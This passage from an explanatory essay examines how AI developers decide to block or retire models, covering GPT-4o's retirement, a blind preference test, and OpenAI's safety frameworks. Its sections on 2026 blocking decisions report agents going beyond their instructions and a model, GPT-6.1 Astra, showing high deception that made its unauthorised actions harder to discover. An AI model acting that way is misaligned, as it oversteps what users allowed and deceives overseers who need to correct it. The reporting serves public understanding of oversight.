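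OpenAI retired GPT-4o because few people used it. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026), only 0.1% of users still chose it on any given day. The share was higher among people who could choose it, because OpenAI had restored it only for paying users. Even 0.1% is 500,000 people in a service with 500 million users. OpenAI didn't attribute the retirement to sycophancy, so it is not an example of a blocking rule. A week before announcing it, OpenAI had even made the default personality of GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational.

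### A blind test of the two models

During the protest in August 2025, an anonymous developer built a website for comparing GPT-4o and GPT-5. Visitors picked one of two unlabelled answers in each of 5, 10 or 20 rounds and then learned which model they had preferred. VentureBeat reports that a slight majority of the people who posted their results on social media had preferred GPT-5, and a substantial share had preferred GPT-4o.

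This suggests that some of the complaints were about losing a familiar name, but the evidence is weak. People chose whether to post their results, and VentureBeat doesn't report the number of votes. The often-quoted 213,000 is a count of views. The site also used GPT-5 without its reasoning mode.

The developer told both models to give short answers without formatting, because visitors could otherwise tell them apart too easily. This removed some of the differences people were complaining about. One user, for example, was upset that GPT-5 gave a single sentence where an older model would have written a short paragraph. A few rounds of single answers also can't reproduce months of conversation, so the test can't show that GPT-4o's supporters were wrong about their own preference.

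### What OpenAI blocked in 2026

OpenAI's best-known blocking decisions in 2026 concerned agents that went beyond their instructions, not chatbots that flattered people. In July, OpenAI disclosed in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that staff trying out a model for long tasks had run into new kinds of failure that its tests had not covered. The company paused their access, turned the failures into new tests and later restored limited access. A blocking rule would not have caught these failures beforehand, because it can only use existing tests.

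On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what people had asked it to do without checking with them. Deception can also be a fault in an ordinary chatbot, but here it made an agent's unauthorised actions harder to discover.

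The model also had advantages that might have raised a weighted score. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*, writes that the model was expected to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reports Jain as saying that it had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. A user who saw only the finished work might well have preferred the more persistent agent.

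The reports mention no trial with ordinary users, though. The decision therefore shows that poor results on alignment tests can stop a release, but not that they would have stopped this one if users had favoured the model in an A/B test, as they did in April 2025. The delay did fairly little harm, since a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was available by early December.

### The written rules

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes how a model moves from research to staff use and then to public release. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a detailed summary in Japanese, a safety review must assess both the model and its safeguards before each move. Before staff can use a model outside its isolated research environment, OpenAI tests whether it evades security restrictions and replays earlier coding tasks with it. More tests follow before public release,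 and outsiders run some of them for the most capable models. If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI can stop training or withhold the model.

日本時事新聞 mostly lists dangers from agents that escape their restrictions or leak confidential data, and from people who want help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. It does not list chatbots that praise bad business plans. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* also deals with misaligned models during training. It argues that developers should have to document their safety measures before continuing the most advanced reinforcement learning.

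OpenAI's other rules for blocking releases cover even more extreme risks. Its older *Preparedness Framework* forbids releasing a model with "High" dangerous capability until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, deals with catastrophes that could kill more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Of these commitments, only the May 2025 promise clearly treats a chatbot's personality as a reason to block a release.

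Other developers' best-known rules, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, similarly set thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Anthropic also publishes sycophancy scores, but doing so doesn't commit it to a limit. Some companies do much less. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failing grades for safety. Those grades cover safety practice as a whole, so they don't show how each company would handle a popular but flattering chatbot.

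### Who applies the rule

A written rule still depends on people who could waive it. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders can accept or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), which monitors whether OpenAI's nonprofit keeps control of the company.

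Several critics think this leaves too much to the company. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) agrees with the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra but argues that a private company should not be responsible for making it. In the Science Media Centre's collection of comments, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford calls for independent oversight, and Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield calls for government-led regulation. The same objection applies when a company releases a model because its users like it, since the company also decides which users to ask and what to ask them.

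Barez adds that training a model to do better on the tests it failed may not remove the underlying problem. So if a developer blocks the release of the café owner's chatbot for missing flaws in 300 business plans, the developer should test the corrected version on new plans and on other kinds of advice.
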